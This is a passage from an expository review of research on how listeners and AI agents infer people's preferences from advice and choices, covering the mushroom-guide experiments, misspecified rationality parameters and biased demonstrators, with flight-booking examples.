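| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
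| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is the best advice for a tourist who visits only this patch. It helps much less on later patches, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom and the tourist picks at random in the rest. "Green is +2" doesn't help on this patch, which has nothing green, but it is the most useful advice elsewhere. At H = 4 it has the highest score of the five.

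The guides' choices shifted in the direction the model predicts. They favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when he was visiting two or four. At least 93 of the 99 guides used both kinds of advice. Across all horizons, the guides gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions.

### Inferring the horizon

A pragmatic listener infers the feature values from the guide's advice. He starts with 15,625 possible reward functions (five values for each of six features) and gives more weight to those that would have made the guide likely to say what she said. Suppose she tells him to take the spotted red mushroom in the patch above. He learns that spots are probably worth more than stripes, and that spotted red mushrooms are probably worth more than solid blue ones. In a patch with no spotted red mushrooms, he can still make an informed choice, whereas a literal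 listener picks at random.

How much he should read into her advice depends on how far ahead she was thinking. If she cared only about this patch, then "spotted is +1" may just be her way of pointing at one mushroom. If she was thinking about many patches, her choice to mention spots suggests that they matter in general. A listener who doesn't know the horizon can infer it together with the reward function:

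P(θ | u, M) ∝ Σ P(u | θ, M, H) × P(H) × P(θ)

The sum runs over the possible horizons. It works because guides with short horizons prefer different advice from guides with long ones. If the guide in the example chose among only those five utterances with β_S = 3, she would give the instruction with probability 0.40 at H = 1 and 0.10 at H = 4, so an instruction is evidence of a short horizon. She would say "green is +2" with probability 0.003 at H = 1 and 0.28 at H = 4, so that is strong evidence of a long one.

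Sumers and colleagues gave the guides' real advice to five listeners and calculated the reward each would earn in an average future patch.

| Listener | Mean future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

Picking at random earns 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon therefore got a little over half of the possible reward from a single piece of advice.

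Assuming too long a horizon hurt the listener less in this experiment than earlier simulations might suggest. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a listener that made this mistake did worse than a literal one, but every simulated guide had a horizon of 1. In the experiment, two thirds of the design involved longer horizons, and the listener that always assumed H = 4 comfortably beat the literal listener. The averages don't show whether it also did better with guides whose tourists visited only one patch.

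The listener who inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one who knew it. If the guides had followed the model exactly, knowing the horizon could only have helped. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the guides did not follow it perfectly, even when the experimenters controlled the horizon. For example, a guide whose tourist was visiting one patch may sometimes have given general advice, and a listener who infers the horizon can adapt to that.

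The difference was only 0.011 points, though. It was highly significant in the researchers' test, but the test treated all 2,772 pieces of advice as independent. Each guide had supplied 28 of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The order also reversed in a second test, in which the listeners went on to learn from experience. Each simulated listener started with what it had inferred from the advice, picked 25 mushrooms, and received a noisy reward after each pick. The listener given the horizon lost 9.42 points in total compared with always picking the best mushroom available, and the one that inferred it lost 9.55. Sumers and colleagues suggest that inferring the horizon left that listener less certain about the values. The literal listener lost 10.23 points, and a learner with no advice lost 12.14.

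The literal listener lost more partly because he kept following his instruction whenever he could, even after finding better mushrooms. In 57 per cent of instructions, the guide had named something other than the best of the nine kinds. This figure is not an error rate, because only a third of patches contain the best kind, a spotted green mushroom, and even a perfect guide would have to name another kind in the rest.

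### Choosing a value for β_S

Sumers and colleagues set β_S by trying every whole number from 1 to 10 and comparing the mean future reward of their two main listeners.

| Listener | β_S = 1 | β_S = 2 | β_S = 3 | β_S = 4 | β_S = 5 | β_S = 6 or 7 | β_S = 8, 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows H | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Infers H | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

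They used 3 for both. The listener who knew the horizon did very slightly better at 2, but the difference was not significant.

They chose this value using the same 2,772 pieces of advice that they used to evaluate the listeners. This gives the pragmatic listeners a small unfair advantage over the literal listener, which had no setting tuned this way. The advantage can't explain much of their lead, however, because both score above the literal listener's 0.79 at every value in the table. Guessing any value from 2 to 5 would have lowered the score by at most 0.02 points. Even a guess of 1 or 10 would have lowered it by less than the 0.11 points lost by wrongly assuming that every guide had a horizon of 1.

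The two listeners lost 0.06 and 0.09 points when β_S was set to 1 instead of 3, and 0.04 and 0.03 points when it was set to 10. Both changes are roughly threefold, so underestimating these guides' rationality was somewhat worse than overestimating it. These results are for single pieces of advice, chosen from a menu by people who had passed a test on the values. A listener who hears 20 pieces of advice from the same guide would multiply 20 probabilities together, so an error in β_S could matter more.

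The table shows which value was most useful to the listeners, not which one best described the guides. Measuring the guides' own β_S would require finding the value that makes their choices most probable. The two values can differ when the model is wrong in other ways, because a lower β_S makes the listener draw weaker conclusions, which limits the harm from those errors.

The value of 3 also depends on the units of usefulness, which here are mushroom points, not log probabilities. Doubling all the points would halve the best β_S, provided the literal listener's inverse temperature were halved as well. A designer therefore can't simply apply the 3 from this experiment to flights priced in dollars.

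The result also depends on the literal listener the guides are assumed to have in mind. Sumers and colleagues fixed this listener's inverse temperature at 3 because its noise is hard to distinguish from the guide's. If they had assumed a noisier listener, descriptions would have been less useful, and a different β_S might have come out best. Their earlier simulations, which used no human data, set β_S to 10.

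### Where the model expected exaggeration

Pragmatic reasoning helped a great deal with instructions, where the listener who inferred the horizon earned 0.42 points more than the literal listener. It hurt slightly with descriptions, where the same listener earned 0.07 points less. By these figures, a listener who reasoned pragmatically about instructions but interpreted descriptions literally would have earned between 0.97 and 0.98 points on average, more than any listener in the experiment.

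Descriptions caused trouble because the model scores the guide's utterances only by what the tourist picks, not by whether he believes the truth. In the example patch, "spotted is +1" is true, but it leaves the literal listener with a 9 per cent chance of picking a bad mushroom. The false claim "spotted is +2" reduces that to about half a per cent. It also scores higher at longer horizons, because a tourist who has heard about only one feature does better if he follows that information more firmly.

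The 2021 simulations had already shown how strong this incentive is. A speaker that chose what to say based on the listener's reward, and considered only one set of three options, told the truth 36 per cent of the time. Perfect rationality raised this to just 49 per cent. The speaker was fully truthful only when it was perfectly rational and considered all nine options.

Human guides almost always told the truth, even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. A listener who expects exaggeration misinterprets them. When the listener hears "spotted is +1", he considers it quite plausible that spots are really worth 2, or some other value, so he discards part of what the guide said.

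A higher β_S makes this worse. At H = 1 in the example patch, the model guide is 1.2 times as likely to say "spotted is +2" as "spotted is +1" if β_S is 1. The ratio rises to 1.9 at β_S = 3 and 8.5 at β_S = 10. This may partly explain why the listeners did worse at high values. If so, 3 is a compromise between instructions, which the model explains fairly well, and descriptions, which it doesn't. It would then be weak evidence of how carefully people choose their words.

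The experiment may have encouraged honesty. Participants had to pass a quiz on the true values before starting, and the button for giving a description was labelled "Teach Them". The attention checks also removed people who gave false values too often. But those checks offered a choice between +1 and −1, and the true value was also the one that led the tourist to a good mushroom, so the checks wouldn't have caught someone who merely exaggerated. The study would be worth repeating with instructions that tell guides only to maximise the tourist's score.

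Some of the pragmatic listener's inferences from descriptions were reasonable. From "green is +2", the listener also inferred that any marking was unlikely to be worth as much as 2 or as little as −2, since the guide would probably have mentioned it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to both the mushrooms and the flights. They ask people which features mattered in a comparison and treat any feature people leave out as irrelevant to that comparison.

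Sumers and colleagues propose modeling a speaker who still cares about the tourist's reward but also cares whether what he comes to believe is true. Sumers, Ho and colleagues later built a speaker model with both aims in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. A listener who expected such a speaker could take "spotted is +1" much more literally while still asking why she mentioned spots at all.

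## What happens when the listener misjudges how noisy the speaker is?

Suppose the traveller has weights θ1, so the expensive JetBlue flight A is her favourite, but she misreads a fare and asks for the cheap flight B. The agent initially assigns equal probability to θ1 and θ2. How far her mistake misleads the agent depends on its *assumed value*, β̂, the β it uses in its calculations, which may differ from the β that describes her.

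The table shows how strongly the slip favours θ2, the wrong weights. In the middle column she clicks B, so the agent is certain which flight she means. In the last column she says "the cheapest flight", and the agent interprets her words with the same base listener as before.

| β̂ | Odds against θ1 if she clicks on B | Odds against θ1 if she says "the cheapest flight" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
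| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 11.6 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 148 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| infinity | θ1 excluded for good | 26 to 1 |

The click lowers the agent's credence in θ1 from 0.5 to 0.39 at β̂ = 1, and to 0.08 at β̂ = 5. Doubt about what her words mean limits the damage only when β̂ is high.

The agent can easily recover from one slip as long as β̂ is finite. If she clicks on A the next day, its credence in θ1 returns to 0.53 whether it assumes β̂ = 1 or β̂ = 5. But if she slips more often than the agent expects, it can become confident in the wrong weights. Suppose her true β is 1, so she picks her favourite only 48 per cent of the time, and she chooses among the same three flights five times. If the agent assumes β̂ = 5, there is a 21 per cent chance that it ends up more than 95 per cent sure of the wrong weights. If it assumes β̂ = 1, it can't become more than 90 per cent sure of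 the wrong weights, even if she clicks on B all five times.

The opposite mistake does less harm here. If her true β is 5 and the agent assumes 1, she will most likely click on A all five times. The agent then favors the right weights, θ1, but its credence in them is 0.94 when it should be almost 1.

### Three arguments for guessing low

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions, each with a short proof that establishes somewhat less than they claim.

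According to the first, if a person always makes the best choice, no reward function makes her choices more probable than the true one does, at any finite β̂. A low β̂ would therefore be safe even with a perfect chooser. The proof considers only the numerator of the softmax, exp(β̂ r), for the option she chose. Multiplying rewards by a positive β̂ doesn't change which reward function makes that term largest. But the denominator also depends on the reward function, and including it can make the claim false.

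For example, suppose a traveller with weights θ1 chooses perfectly and always clicks on A. At β̂ = 1, the agent expects a θ1 traveller to click on A with probability 0.48. It expects a traveller with weights (1, 0), who doesn't care about fares, to do so with probability 0.58, because B and C are worth nothing to her. After 20 clicks on A, the odds favour (1, 0) over θ1 by 37 to 1. Because the agent expects mistakes and sees none, it concludes that the other flights are worse than they are. It would then treat a 100-dollar Delta flight and a 300-dollar one as equally good. Clicks on other screens could correct this, since a traveller who always picks the cheaper of two Delta flights clearly cares about fares.

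The second proposition is that the agent becomes more confident as β̂ increases, meaning that the entropy of its beliefs falls. Ghosal and colleagues show this only for the two extremes, β̂ = 0, where the agent learns nothing from a choice, and infinity, where each choice becomes a constraint. Confidence doesn't always rise steadily between them. For example, an agent might be comparing a traveller with weights (1, 0.8) to one who values all flights equally. A click on B, the first traveller's second choice, is slight evidence for her at β̂ = 1, favours neither traveller at about 2.4, and is evidence against her at higher values.

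The third proposition concerns slips. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward function decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The softmax's denominator includes the better option she passed over, so

P(choice | r, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ × gap)

where the gap is the difference in reward between the better option and the one she chose. When the θ1 traveller clicks on B, the gap is 0.5, so the bound is 0.61 at β̂ = 1 and 0.08 at β̂ = 5. The actual probabilities are 0.29 and 0.07.

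This is only an upper limit, so the likelihood can rise a little before it falls. The agent's beliefs also depend on how well the rival hypotheses explain the slip. B is the θ2 traveller's favourite, so its probability under θ2 climbs towards 1 as β̂ increases. If the θ1 traveller had clicked on C, which is nobody's favourite, the odds against θ1 at β̂ = 5 would be only 3.3 to 1. A high β̂ therefore does the most harm when someone's mistake is the option that a person with different preferences would like best.

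### Tests with demonstrations, comparisons and stops

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the effect of β̂ in experiments, none of which used speech as feedback. In most of the experiments, simulated people gave a robot feedback about routes across a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours. They either demonstrated a route, chose the better of two routes, or decided when to stop the robot along its path. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the researchers fixed the overall size of the four values.

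After five pieces of feedback, the robot averaged the remaining possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and planned the best route for that average. The researchers scored it by normalised regret, which is 0 for a robot that plans with the true reward function and 1 for one that moves at random.

Of the three robots compared, the default assumed β̂ = 1, the second used a value fitted in the calibration phase, and the third knew the true β. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the default robot did significantly worse than the robot with the fitted value, which did nearly as well as the one that knew β. When people were more careful than the default robot assumed, all three had similar regret.

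Underestimating β did increase the squared error in the inferred colour values, although the default robot's routes were about as good. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to every value can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another possible reason is that an unsure robot averages over many different reward functions, which pulls the average values towards zero but can leave their order intact. Planning the best route requires only the order and relative size of the values, so the shrinkage would not affect regret.

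The simulations also included people with systematic biases, who chose according to a softmax with β = 1 over distorted values. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Fitting β reduced the regret from demonstrations for myopic and extremal people, but not for optimists or pessimists.

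| Robot | Mean regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes β̂ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fits β̂ | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Knows both biases exactly | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Ghosal and colleagues also tried other default values of β̂ with myopic demonstrators. A robot that assumed β̂ = 5 did even worse than one that assumed 1, while a robot that assumed 0.5 came closer to the performance of the one with a fitted value. A low β̂ can therefore make up for some errors that aren't random, because the robot draws weaker conclusions from them. But it can't recover information missing from the behaviour. Under some of the strongest biases, all the reward functions explained the demonstrations about equally well, so fitting β did not help.

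The study with seven human participants gave similar results. A fitted β̂ gave significantly better results than β̂ = 1 for demonstrations, which the slippery controls made difficult (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people had unlimited time to answer (p = 0.34). The researchers calculated their error bars by treating 35 trials, five for each person, as independent. If they did the same in the significance tests, the p-values are probably too small.

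The largest benefit came when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

### Asking the right question

A booking agent must also choose between letting the traveller pick from all three flights and asking only whether she prefers A or B. If θ1 and θ2 are the only possibilities, the narrower question is better, because it prevents her from choosing C, which would reveal little about her preferences. At β = 1, her answer to "A or B?" gives the agent about a quarter more information on average than a free choice among the three. At β = 5, she rarely picks C even when she can, so the advantage shrinks to 3 per cent.

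When many reward functions are possible, the agent has no good way to choose which pair of options to ask about, so it is more likely to waste a comparison on something the person doesn't care about. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative for noisy people and demonstrations for careful ones, even when a person's β was the same for both kinds of feedback. They had expected demonstrations to always be more informative, because someone giving one chooses among all possible routes.

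A robot that misjudges β can therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then misinterpret the feedback it receives. To separate the two problems, Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot could use the correct β for one step and a default for the other. In one case, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values was especially important when choosing what feedback to ask for, because the default made the robot underestimate how reliable comparisons were. In another case, the default was 10 and the true values were between 0.1 and 1. With that default, the robot mostly asked for the right feedback (demonstrations), and using the correct values was more important when interpreting it.

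The first case is an exception to the advice to guess a low rationality parameter. An agent that underestimates how carefully a traveller answers "JetBlue or Delta?" may stop asking her such questions, even though her answers would have been its best evidence.

### Very small amounts of data

A more recent test also favours low values. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for inferring reward functions from demonstrations in large environments while tracking uncertainty, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a supplementary experiment, which may not have been peer reviewed, they simulated demonstrators in grid worlds with four values of β, ranging from random behaviour to optimal. For each demonstrator, they trained the learner with each of the same four values as β̂. They repeated this 30 times, giving the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and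 compared the probability it gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it.

With little data, the learner did best when β̂, its estimate of the demonstrator's rationality, was deliberately set too low. As the number of demonstrations grew, its performance depended more on how close β̂ was to the true value. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that it seems better to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

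Surprisingly, a wrong value did better than the true one. If a learner has the right prior and the right model of the demonstrator, and applies Bayes' rule exactly, no other way of using the same data can earn more reward on average, so the advantage of underestimating β must have another source. The learner's prior may not have matched the grid worlds, or the approximations that make the method fast may have left it overconfident, which a low β̂ would offset. The measure might also matter, since it compares probabilities of actions, not rewards. Underestimating β may therefore not help a learner that uses a different method.

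### Why a low value did worse with the mushroom guides

The only one of these comparisons that used people's words suggests that guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. When Sumers and colleagues tried values of β_S from 1 to 10 on the mushroom guides' advice, both pragmatic listeners earned less at 1 than at 10, and the best values lay in between. This doesn't contradict the grid experiments, because it concerns β_S rather than β. But the reason for guessing low seems to apply to both, since a listener who assumes a low β_S also draws cautious conclusions.

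The difference may come from how the listener uses those conclusions. The robot in the grid experiments always planned the best route according to its estimates, but the pragmatic listener in the mushroom task picked a mushroom using a softmax over his estimates, with an inverse temperature of 3. If he draws weak conclusions from the advice, his estimates stay close to zero and his choices become more random, even if he has ranked the mushrooms correctly.

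Suppose three mushrooms are worth 1, 0 and −1 points. A listener who estimates their values correctly picks the best one with probability 0.95 and earns 0.95 points on average. A more cautious listener estimates 0.2, 0 and −0.2. He has them in the right order but picks the best one with probability 0.54 and earns only 0.38 points on average. If both listeners always picked the mushroom with the highest estimate, they would both earn 1 point.

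One could test this hypothesis by scoring the same 2,772 pieces of advice with a listener who always picks the mushroom he rates highest. If the softmax causes the gap between 1 and 10, most of that gap should disappear.

Another plausible explanation is that these well-informed guides made few bad mistakes, and overestimating a speaker's rationality does harm mainly when she makes them. Each listener also heard only one piece of advice, so mistakes could not add up. A rationality parameter of 10 might do much worse with tired guides or longer conversations.

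If the first explanation is correct, it would also matter for booking agents. A low β̂ works fairly well for agents that book the flight they rate highest. But another agent might change a traveller's existing booking only if her estimated gain is at least half a point. If a low β̂ shrinks its estimates, that agent could leave her on a flight she likes less, even when it correctly ranks another one higher.

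### When a wrong value does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the listener's only mistake is to use the wrong β, the inferred reward function still ranks all courses of action correctly. This seems to conflict with the grid experiments.

The traveller's choices of flight depend only on the product of β and her weights, so the inferred weights can make up for an error in β̂. If she has weights (1, 0.5) and β = 1, an agent that assumes β̂ = 5 eventually settles on weights of (0.2, 0.1), which rank every set of flights in the same order as hers.

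Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β is the only error about behaviour for which the softmax model guarantees the full ranking. They also prove a weaker guarantee for mistakes that don't follow a softmax. The listener can still learn which behaviour is best, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes optimal behaviour, with β̂ set to infinity, has neither guarantee.

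These guarantees depend on conditions that the grid experiments didn't meet. The first is unlimited data, but Ghosal and colleagues gave the robot five pieces of feedback. The earlier example showed that an agent can become confident of the wrong weights after five clicks.

The second condition is that the inferred weights can grow or shrink to compensate for the error in β̂. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the size of the weights, and in the flight task Lin and colleagues allowed no weight above 1. Restricting the weights also caused the error about the perfect chooser. The agent that assumed β̂ = 1 inferred that she didn't care about fares, because (1, 0) predicted her clicks on A better than (1, 0.5) did. If it had also considered (5, 2.5), which gives A a probability of 0.90, it would have chosen those weights, which rank every set of flights correctly.

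Third, the traveller's true β has to be the same in every context. Suppose she puts a weight of 1 on JetBlue and 0.5 on cheapness, but pays little attention to airlines (β = 1) and a lot of attention to fares (β = 5). On screens where two flights differ only in airline, her log-odds of picking JetBlue are 1 × 1 = 1. On screens where they differ only by one unit of cheapness, her log-odds of picking the cheaper flight are 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. An agent that uses a single β̂ will conclude that cheapness matters 2.5 times as much to her as JetBlue, when it matters half as much. Given a choice between A and B, the agent will book the wrong flight, and neither more data nor a different β̂ will fix that.

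### Confidence and conflicting evidence

Even an agent that would eventually get the ranking right has to act before then, and β̂ affects how sure it is when it acts. After a click on A, an agent that assumes β̂ = 5 has a credence of 0.93 in θ1. If the traveller's true β is 1, that credence should be 0.64. In the flight game, guessing was worthwhile on average only if the assistant was more than 80 per cent sure. On any screen where θ1 and θ2 favour different flights, the overconfident agent would therefore guess when it should have asked for help.

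The agent also has to weigh each new request against what it already knows. Suppose a year of bookings has left it with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of θ1, and then the traveller clicks on B. At β̂ = 1, its credence in θ1 falls from 0.90 to 0.85. At β̂ = 5, it falls to 0.44, so one click outweighs a year of bookings. If the agent doesn't know which value to use, it can give each a probability of one half and average the likelihoods, which lowers its credence to 0.72.

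The same problem arises when an agent combines different kinds of feedback. If it overestimates β for the speaker's spoken requests but not for her clicks, it will follow her words too often when the two conflict.

### Small errors elsewhere in the model

The result about β doesn't carry over to other parts of the listener's model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all behaviour the same way. If only β is wrong, the distance is 0. But if the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, is even slightly wrong, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

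The discounting result excludes settings where actions don't affect what happens next, so it doesn't apply to the flight task, where a booking doesn't affect the next screen. It could apply to a robot that infers preferences from instructions about a long sequence of actions. Skalse and Abate find the same sensitivity to errors about what each action leads to. Both results describe the worst case, and they note that restricting the possible reward functions might rule out some of the bad outcomes.

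Another theorem in the same paper, more relevant to noisy speakers, shows that a very small error in the listener's model of the speaker's choices can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences, because two reward functions can rank behaviour very differently and yet produce almost the same choices. For example, at β = 1, a traveller who values JetBlue at 0.01 points picks it over an otherwise identical flight 50.25 per cent of the time, while one who dislikes it by the same amount picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. A listener whose model of these choices is off by half a percentage point can mistake one traveller for the other.

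The mistake hardly matters for these two travellers, since they lose only a hundredth of a point from booking the wrong airline. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this as the largest possible error. But a traveller who values JetBlue at a full point and has a β of 0.01 also picks it 50.25 per cent of the time. If the agent's model had the same half-point error for her, she would lose a full point on every such booking.

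## What if the speaker's departures from the best option are not random?

Suppose a booking site lists flights by price, cheapest first, and a traveller never reads past the first line. Her weights are θ1, so she would be happiest with the expensive JetBlue flight, A, but she asks for the cheap flight, B, every time. The agent can recover from one misread fare because the next request is probably for A, but this traveller's next request will be for B again.

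At β̂ = 1, each click on B favours θ2 over θ1 by 1.55 to 1, so after ten clicks the odds are 79 to 1. Assuming more noise only delays the mistake. The agent needs about 105 clicks to reach the same odds at β̂ = 0.1, and only two at β̂ = 5. An agent that assumes β̂ = 0 avoids the mistake but learns nothing from any choice.

Estimating β from her clicks makes the inference worse. Suppose the agent considers β = 1 and β = 5 along with the two sets of weights, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. After five clicks on B, it gives β = 5 a probability of 0.96 and θ1 a probability of 0.004. Her choices are perfectly consistent, which the model treats as evidence of a high β. Skalse and Abate prove a guarantee for errors that don't follow a softmax, but it doesn't apply here because it holds only if she picks the best option most often.

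Her habit misleads the agent so badly because a flight's position on the list matches its price. If the site shuffled its list, she would ask for A, B and C equally often, and the evidence for θ2 would build up about 20 times more slowly. The agent could also add a feature for being first on the list and learn from the shuffled screens that this feature explains all her requests. It would then recognize that it still doesn't know what she likes. On a site that always sorts by price, the first flight is always the cheapest, so no number of requests can reveal whether she wants the cheapest flight or just asks for the first one.

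### Biases the listener knows about

An agent can sometimes learn more from a biased traveller than from an unbiased one, if it knows about the bias. Suppose the site adds a cheap JetBlue flight, D, at the bottom of the list. D is the best flight under both θ1 and θ2, so a traveller who always asks for her favourite asks for D either way, and the agent can't tell which feature she cares about more. A traveller who never looks at the last flight asks for A under θ1 and B under θ2. If the agent knows that she skips the last flight, it can infer which feature matters more to her from a single clear request.

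Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect in simulated people who plan sequences of actions. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is what the best action a would earn on average, counting the immediate reward r plus the value of the next situation s′ multiplied by the discount rate γ. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this equation at a time.

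| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with a softmax | Chooses noisily |
| The probabilities P | Tilt them towards good or bad results, or make them more or less certain | Is optimistic or pessimistic, or misjudges how much control she has |
| The reward r | Compress large rewards and multiply losses | Is more sensitive to losses |
| The sum of present and future | Use the larger of the two | Cares about the most intense moment |
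| The discount rate γ | Lower it, replace it with a hyperbolic formula, or stop planning after a few steps | Is short-sighted |

The experiments used simulations because an experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases. Scoring the inferences would also require knowing what the volunteer really wants, which is what has to be inferred.

The first test used 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions and an observer that knew exactly how each person planned. After 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except sensitivity to losses had at least one setting that revealed the reward function better than perfect planning did. An optimist revealed the most, followed by someone who treated all possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then a softmax chooser with β = 10.

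Perfect planners reveal less about their preferences because many different reward functions can lead them to do the same thing. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. One who planned three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed and swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.50 for the short-sighted driver and 0.25, no better than guessing, for the far-sighted one.

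Chan and colleagues also prove that a softmax chooser can reveal her reward function completely in cases where a perfect chooser reveals nothing, because her mistakes show how strong her preferences are. But the proof assumes that the observer knows her exact choice probabilities, and estimating those would take a great many requests.

Most of these biases affect how people plan ahead, so they don't apply when someone asks for a single flight. A bias also helps the agent infer preferences only if what the person does still depends on what she wants. The traveller who always asks for the first flight reveals nothing about which airlines or fares she prefers, even if the agent knows her habit.

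Knowing the bias matters a great deal. When the observer treated biased people as softmax choosers with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A prior that treats 64 reward functions as equally likely gives the true one a probability of 1/64, so an observer that does worse than the prior typically gives it less than that. Using the wrong model hurt the observer's inferences far more than having to learn from one bias rather than another.

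For example, a grid might contain a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead overlooks the larger reward and goes to the small one. The softmax observer assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and assuming β = 10 makes an observer confident. A lower β would probably have narrowed the gap, as it did in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of short-sighted demonstrators. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still often beat the softmax observer. With short-sighted people, it did so even when it confused a low discount rate with planning only a few steps ahead.

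### How accurate does the model have to be?

No listener has a perfect model of how people speak, so it matters how easily small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and an encouraging one, both about demonstrations.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a joystick. For any model of the person and any set of observed actions, however small an error we allow in the model, we can describe a person who stays within that margin and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose true weights are far from the ones the observer infers. The distance can be half the largest distance between any two sets of weights under consideration. (The theorem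 as stated gives a slightly larger distance, but that can't hold when the inferred weight is in the middle of its range.) Hong and colleagues construct this person by making her much keener on the observed actions, within a window so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes.

This can rarely happen with a menu of three flights, but it can easily happen with speech, because any exact sentence is rare. Suppose an agent expects one θ1 traveller in 10,000 and one θ2 traveller in 100,000 to say "JetBlue me home". The agent is right about θ1, but one θ2 traveller in 1,000 actually says it, because the phrase comes from an advertisement for cheap fares. On hearing the phrase, the agent favours θ1 by ten to one when it should favour θ2 by the same ratio.

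Yet its model of θ2 travellers is almost perfect by the measure that Hong and colleagues use, the *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the actions the person really takes. It is 0 for a perfect model and about 0.004 here. The error also rarely matters, because travellers hardly ever use the phrase. Hong and colleagues likewise consider their worst case unlikely in practice, since it requires the model to be wrong about exactly the actions that are observed.

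Their encouraging result is a bound on the average squared distance between the true weights, θ*, and the inferred ones, θ̃:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

If a better model halves the divergence, the bound on the error halves too. The result depends on two assumptions:

- Exactly one set of weights must fit the data best.
- The logarithm of each action's probability must be *strongly concave* in the weights, both for the person and in the model. As the weights change, a graph of it must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can't become more likely again as it rises further.

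If a traveller's choice of flight follows a softmax with a finite β, it comes close to meeting the second assumption, because the graph never bends upwards, though it can be flat. With three flights and eight features, many changes to the weights leave the differences between the three rewards unchanged, so c is zero on any one screen. A variety of screens might fix this, because the proof adds up the evidence from all the observations. At infinite β the assumption fails, because each choice is then only a constraint on the weights.

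A speaker's words can violate the assumption even when her choices satisfy it. Suppose a traveller says "anything but the mid-priced one" whenever she wants the cheapest or the most expensive of three flights. The flights differ only in cheapness, on which they score 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 5, as her weight on cheapness goes from −2 to 0 to 2, the probability that she says this falls from 99 per cent to 67 per cent and then rises back to 99 per cent. The same can happen with any phrase that suits people with opposite tastes.

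The traveller who always asks for the first flight violates both assumptions. Her requests have the same probability whatever her weights are, so the graph is flat and every set of weights explains her behaviour equally well. The bound is therefore most useful for speakers whose errors are mild and whose words still reflect their preferences.

Hong and colleagues found the relationship they expected in simulations of short-sighted people and of people who misjudged how the world works. They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The observer's estimate of the landing pad's location became steadily more accurate as its model of the player moved from near-perfect flying towards the imitation. The location was the only number the observer had to infer,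 though, which is much easier than inferring eight weights from a few requests.

For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the inferred reward function that shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate found that even a slight error in the discount rate can leave the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any, including different ones that lead to the same behaviour.

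### People who choose their signals to teach

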